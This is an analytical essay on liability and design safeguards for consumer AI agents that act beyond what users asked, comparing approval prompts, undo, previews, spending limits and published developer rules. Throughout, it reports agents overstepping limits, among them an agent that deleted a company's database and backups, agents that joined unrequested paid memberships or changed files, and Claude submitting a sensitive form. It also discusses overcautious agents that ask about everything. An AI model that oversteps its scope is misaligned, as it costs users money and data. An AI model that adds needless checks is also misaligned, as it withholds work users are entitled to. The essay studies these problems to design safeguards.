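An approval prompt that takes five seconds costs about €0.021 if the user's time is worth €15 an hour. One prompt per task is worthwhile only if it prevents more than about 35% of the loss from overreach. Five prompts cost about €0.104, so they would cost more than they saved even if they stopped every overreach.

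A prompt that takes five seconds to answer has to stop 35% of the loss, and whether it would is a close question. In the consumer experiment on permission policies, people who decided on every action refused 60% of the overreach, but they took 7.9 seconds over each decision. At that speed, a prompt has to stop about 55% of the loss. People whose own rule was "ask" refused only a third of the overreach.

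Suppose an undo function costs €0.005 per task and can reverse 70% of the loss. The rest comes from steps it can't reverse, such as sending a message, which occur in 1 task in 20. The builder could ask for approval only before those steps.

| Design | Cost of the measure per task | Loss that remains | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | €0 | €0.060 | €0.060 |
| One prompt in every task, stopping 60% | €0.021 | €0.024 | €0.045 |
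| Five prompts in every task, stopping everything | €0.104 | €0 | €0.104 |
| Undo | €0.005 | €0.018 | €0.023 |
| Undo, plus a prompt before irreversible steps that stops 60% of the rest | €0.006 | €0.007 | €0.013 |

Once undo is in place, adding a prompt to every task costs more than it can save, because the prompt costs €0.021 and the remaining loss is only €0.018. A precaution that looks reasonable on its own may be wasteful when a cheaper one is already in place. Undo takes some of the user's time, but this adds only €0.001 per task if finding and reversing a change takes two minutes.

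All these figures are invented, and whether prompts are worthwhile depends on the size of the loss. If each overreach cost €380, the expected loss would be €0.76 per task, and even five prompts would be worthwhile if they prevented more than about 14% of that loss.

The example also shows why builders may leave out a cheap measure. If only 1 affected user in 20 gets compensation, overreach costs the builder €0.003 per task. Undo costs €0.005, so a builder that considers only its own costs won't add it, although it would save users €0.042. Concern for reputation may change that calculation, but users can't punish a builder for changes they never notice. This is a good argument for a regulator or an industry standard to require undo directly.

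The model developer can reduce the loss too. Halving the rate of overreach would save €0.03 per task in a product with no safeguards, or €30 million over a billion tasks. In a product with undo and selective prompts, it would save about €3.6 million over the same number of tasks. Training is still worth a good deal, because one improved model reaches careless builders' products as well as careful ones. SNARE found that frameworks explained more of the variation in overreach than models did, but that doesn't show how much improving either would cost. Calabresi's idea of a single cheapest avoider is slightly misleading here, because two companies can each have a cheap precaution available, and each should take it.

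### Design measures and how they fail

The simplest way to prevent an unrequested change is to withhold the access needed to make it. An agent with read-only access to a calendar can find a free hour but can't move a dentist appointment. Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Delegation Rights*, an economic study of who should control agents' access to online accounts, want an agent's permissions limited to what its task requires. Permission to compare products would not include paying for them, and permission to summarise messages would not include sending them.

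Builders can't request narrow permissions from a service that doesn't offer them, such as a calendar app that allows only full access or none. An agent that works through a browser where the user is signed in can do nearly anything the user can. Permissions also need to end when the user says so. Vogel relays a report that one tester of the assistant Instinct received a summary of her inbox hours after she disconnected her account.

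A limit written only in the model's instructions is much weaker than one the framework enforces. *Ensuring proper AI security controls* (Lambert, 2026), a developer's blog post about building a personal phone assistant, explains that the model's training may outweigh the instruction, and that the instruction may be lost when the software condenses a long conversation to fit the model's limited working memory. A limit in the framework applies regardless of what the model outputs.

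*Approval prompts* do the most good before irreversible steps, and fewer prompts leave users with less to click through unread. The builder has to know which steps are irreversible. Deleting a file, for example, is reversible on a service with a recycle bin and permanent on one without it, although the command may look identical. Yao points out that coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex may ask before technically risky steps, such as running a command or contacting a network. Such a check can miss a membership because accepting it is technically just another click on a web page. A household agent's checks need to cover payments, contracts and messages to other people.

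A *preview* shows the planned changes before the agent makes them. It suits the photo case better than a bare prompt because the agent can put the doubtful pictures first. A user might look through 460 uncertain matches but never through 5,000 certain ones. A preview goes wrong when something changes before the agent acts, such as a shop's price. Many websites also offer no way to test an order without placing it.

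*Undo* can't always reverse effects outside the app. Restoring an old calendar entry doesn't get back a slot that the dental practice has given to someone else. Undo can also expire too soon. A recovery folder that empties after 30 days is useless to someone who notices the change on day 40, which can easily happen with a photo library that people open twice a year. The saved copies must also be kept where the agent can't delete them. PocketOS had backups, but the agent destroyed them along with the database.

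Undo therefore works best with a plain report of every lasting change. A report such as "Ordered one cartridge, $38. Joined a membership, $9.99 a month until cancelled" would have let the user in the subscription case cancel on the first day. The framework should compile this report from the actions it carried out, because a summary written by the model may omit a step the model misjudged. Users could still miss the membership among forty routine entries, so the report should list payments, deletions and messages first.

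*Spending limits* are easy to understand and enforce, but they only cover money, and a limit on today's payment misses later charges. A $38 cap, for example, would allow a membership with a free first month. A useful cap counts future charges under the same agreement, or blocks recurring charges unless the user has allowed them.

*Logs* help a builder find the fault behind a mistake and stop it from recurring, and they give a claimant evidence, but they don't prevent the original mistake. They also help only if somebody looks at them. According to Vogel, a security control detected only 11 of the 59 incidents in the security firm Manifold's public record. Logs hold private material such as messages and health details, so a builder that keeps everything indefinitely creates a privacy risk for its users.

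### Assigning the measures

The party that can build a preventive measure should normally have the duty to provide it. The product builder therefore has most of the work, but several measures also require help from another party.

| Measure | Main duty | What others need to contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow permissions | Product builder | Apps and websites offer read-only access |
| Prompts before irreversible steps | Product builder | The model developer trains the model to recognise such steps |
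| Previews | Product builder | Shops state recurring charges in a form that software can read |
| Undo | Whoever stores the data | The product builder keeps the saved copies out of the agent's reach |
| Report of every lasting change | Product builder | The user reads a short report |
| Spending limits | Product builder, bank or card network | The user chooses the amount |
| Logs | Product builder | The model developer records which model version ran |
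| Fewer overreaching proposals | Model developer | Product builders pass on reports of failures |

A model developer that sells its own agent has the duties of both developer and builder. One that only supplies a model can publish how often the model overreaches and tell builders which tools are unsafe to connect without a check, though it can't add a recovery folder to their products. Builders have little excuse for ignoring such a warning.

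Users should be responsible only for things that take little time and need no technical knowledge. It is fair to ask them to mention any unusual limit that matters to them, choose a spending cap, back up what they couldn't bear to lose, skim a short report, and complain promptly when something looks wrong. It is also fair to ask them not to share a banking password when a safer connection exists.

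Checking an agent's work for thirty seconds after each task costs the user €0.125 on the figures above, about twice the expected loss, and supervising a whole ten-minute task costs €2.50. A term that requires users to "monitor" everything therefore assigns the duty to the party for whom prevention costs the most. The case for expecting users to keep backups is stronger, because a single automatic backup also protects against theft and broken disks. Backups are a sensible precaution for the user, but they don't excuse a builder who could have kept the deleted pictures for €0.005.

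### What developers tell their models to do

Two large developers have published detailed rules on scope. The rules cover only one of the layers involved, the model's behaviour, but they show what the companies think an agent should do.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how it wants its models to behave, required a "mutually understood scope of autonomy" between user and model. The scope sets which intermediate goals the model may pursue, which side effects are acceptable and when the model must stop and ask. In one example, a user asks the assistant to book everything for a business trip to London. Before booking, the assistant confirms the dates, a total budget of $4,000 and a 24-hour limit for finishing the work. The model must then stay within the agreed scope, even if stepping outside it would seem to serve the user's interests, though it may ask for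 a wider one.

The same document listed purchases, emails and file deletions as side effects to minimise, so it covered the changes in all three invented cases. It favoured steps the assistant itself could reverse, and called for backups and trial runs before any it could not. Its standard was stricter than the law of authorisation. In one example, a user expressly asks the assistant to delete old promotional emails, and the right response is to suggest archiving them instead. OpenAI also warned against scopes so narrow that users get into the habit of confirming everything.

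OpenAI has since reorganised the document, publishing the new version on 29 October 2026. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI now sets boundaries and trains models to respect them, developers direct their applications within those boundaries, and users direct the work. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compares the new version with an earlier one and finds them similar in practice, but regrets one change. The rule on controlling side effects, which no user could previously switch off, is now a user-level rule that a user can override with an explicit instruction.

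That change is defensible for people who knowingly want a faster, less cautious agent. It also makes the wording of the override important in a dispute. "Don't bother me with questions" is not a clear request to stop limiting side effects, and a company shouldn't be able to treat it as one. Mowshowitz also notes a new provision that the model should not bypass a restriction by delegating the forbidden step or taking it indirectly.

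Anthropic relies more on judgement in its constitution, the document that sets out how its Claude models should think and behave. Claude should read a request "neither too literally nor too liberally". If a user asks for one bug to be fixed and Claude notices others, it should point them out but not necessarily fix them. In the photo case, that suggests Claude should report the duplicates and leave them alone. The constitution also lists, as a fault of overcautious models, checking in more than necessary on simple tasks. This approach handles unforeseen requests better than a rule with no exceptions, but a claimant would find it harder to show a breach from a log.

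Neither document guarantees how a model will behave. OpenAI writes that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec", as KIberblick notes in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026). Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) includes cases in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it shouldn't have, though the company found their impact minimal.

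The studies of overreach did not grade models against these documents, but some of their tests cover similar behaviour. In Lim and Neo's audits, all three models sometimes changed files when the user had only asked a question, which is the behaviour the bug example is meant to prevent. Zhang, Li and colleagues found that agents were no more careful when an action would do direct harm, although under OpenAI's rules, they should take extra care with steps that could have serious consequences. A builder therefore can't treat a developer's published rules as a safeguard and has to test the model in its own product.

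The rules may still matter in court. American courts often accept a company's own standards as evidence of what reasonable care requires, without treating them as the legal test. A developer that has published a preference for archiving over deletion can hardly argue that permanent deletion was an unforeseeable danger. Awkwardly, a developer that publishes nothing gives claimants less evidence.

### Three proposals for dividing the duty

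*Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a December 2023 paper by OpenAI researchers, was an early attempt to divide this duty among the model developer, the company that deploys the system, and the user. In its example, a user asks an agent for the ingredients of a Japanese cheesecake and ends up with an expensive plane ticket to Japan. The developer could have made the model more reliable, the deployer could have required approval for the purchase, and the user could have declined to let the agent buy things. The airline could also have required a human customer's consent.

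The paper recommended several now familiar measures, including approval for important actions, cautious defaults, visible activity and a reliable way to stop the agent. It also held that at least one human party should be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm. But it did not specify which party, and when four parties are listed as having been able to act, each has an excuse to wait for the others.

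Yao is more definite. Under the proposed "Reasonable Agent" standard, a developer takes reasonable care if its product has four features:

- The agent describes any high-risk action and obtains confirmation before taking it.
- It shows how certain it is, and on what sources, when it gives advice that people may rely on.
- During long tasks it checks periodically that it is still pursuing the user's goal.
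- The company keeps tamper-evident records.

The standard is attractive partly because a judge can check whether a confirmation step exists without understanding how the model works. It also suits autonomous modes, where a user who knowingly gives up a safeguard may bear more of the loss, but only if the waiver was informed, specific and proportionate to the risk. One permission screen at the start isn't enough for an agent that runs for weeks.

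The standard is weaker on small losses. Its high-risk category covers the ink as well as the membership, so a literal reading would again require prompts in nearly every task. Yao asks only for proportionate checks during long tasks and concedes that users may get used to confirmation steps, though nobody has yet tested whether this happens under the standard. The four features do not include undo, although in the worked example it does more good than a prompt and costs a quarter as much. A court could improve the standard by accepting a working undo function in place of confirmation wherever the change is reversible.

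Zhang and Xu argue that if a website can shut out agents at will, users and agent companies will invest too little in making them work well, because the website can later make that investment worthless. But if users can bring in any agent they like, the agent's provider has too little reason to spend money on protecting others. As a compromise, they propose certification, under which a website must admit agents that meet published requirements for authorisation, logging, security and the like, but may refuse the rest. They support this with a mathematical model and simulations that use illustrative inputs rather than estimates from real markets.

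Their model doesn't determine a liability rule, but they suggest that responsibility should go to whoever is best able to prevent, monitor or control a risk. The resulting table has four parties, and the last column below applies it to the invented cases.

| Party | Main responsibilities | Consequence for the three cases |
|---|---|---|
| Agent provider | Actions outside the scope, missing logs, ignored limits | Answers for all three changes |
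| Host platform | Unfair exclusion of certified agents, careless basic security | Little, unless the shop's or practice's site was insecure |
| Account holder | Malicious or fraudulent use, knowingly overriding required warnings | Nothing, on the facts given |
| Independent certifier | Grossly negligent or corrupt review | Possible, if it approved an agent that could delete without recovery |

This is the clearest of the three proposals for a consumer because it defines going beyond the scope as the provider's responsibility. The table doesn't include the user's ordinary carelessness. That seems right for a user who didn't read a prompt, but too generous to one who learned of the membership in January and let it run until April.

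The table also has no row for a model developer that isn't the agent provider. Consumers may not object, since they are better off with one clear defendant than two doubtful ones. But the gap matters a great deal to a small builder that has to pay for a fault in someone else's model, particularly if its contract with the developer caps what it can recover. The table defines the host platform's duties too narrowly as well. A shop can mark a membership as optional in a form that software can read, probably for less than it would cost every builder to interpret every shop's checkout page, so by Calabresi's reasoning the shop should do it.

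### Objections to strict duties

Critics worry that a builder with a strict duty will protect itself by making the agent ask about everything. This worry is economically sound, because the builder bears the loss while the user spends the time answering. If an extra prompt stopped 10% of the loss in the worked example, it would save a fully liable builder €0.006 per task and cost the user €0.021. The builder would gain by adding the prompt, even though the two together would be worse off.

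Builders would gain much less from excessive prompts if a click on a vague or routine one didn't shift liability to the user. Users also notice constant questions, unlike a hidden membership, and can leave a product that pesters them. A regulator could treat excessive prompts as a design fault, since they make the important ones less effective. Some over-asking would probably remain, especially in the first years of a new duty, while companies don't know what courts will accept.

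Strict duties may also favour large firms. Suppose certification costs €100,000 a year. A company whose agent performs 50 million tasks a year pays €0.002 for each. A newcomer with 500,000 tasks pays €0.20, more than three times the entire expected loss of €0.06. Zhang and Xu acknowledge that certification can become an entry barrier. They add that a website that runs its own certification may use safety requirements to keep out rivals to its own assistant.

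They propose lighter checks for low-risk tasks, published standards, a right of appeal and, where a website competes with the agents it admits, independent certifiers under public oversight. These would help, but the choice of duty matters more. The cost of undo, reports and spending limits grows mainly with use, and a small firm can buy or reuse much of the software. A rule requiring firms to keep deleted files recoverable is therefore easier on newcomers than one requiring an annual audit. If a small firm can't afford even a basic safeguard, exempting it would leave its customers to bear the losses, and its low prices would then do little for competition.

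Strict duties might also discourage useful initiative. Agents appeal to users partly because they notice what users overlook, and OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that models should "exercise good judgment in situations their instructions don't explicitly address". Nearly everyone in the consumer experiment approved of the unrequested call to the airport, and an agent that never went beyond its instructions would not have made it.

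Usually the agent can suggest a change without making it. Telling the user "The shop has a membership that would save you $6 on delivery" provides nearly all the benefit of initiative without the monthly charge. Suggestions fail when the user can't answer in time. If an agent finds a fare at 3 a.m. that is €90 cheaper and expires at 6, waiting for a sleeping user to reply means losing it, and in Calabresi's sum a missed €90 saving counts as much as a €90 fee. Users who want such bargains can authorise them beforehand, with a cap. For users who didn't think to do so, a cautious agent will sometimes be more expensive than one that acts without asking.

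Besides cost, it matters whether the user has actually made the decision. The new Model Spec, in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, tells the model not to treat its prediction of what a user might eventually decide as a decision the user has already made. An agent might guess correctly nineteen times out of twenty that its user would take the cheaper flight, but the twentieth user, who had promised to travel with a friend on the original one, would have a good reason to say no.
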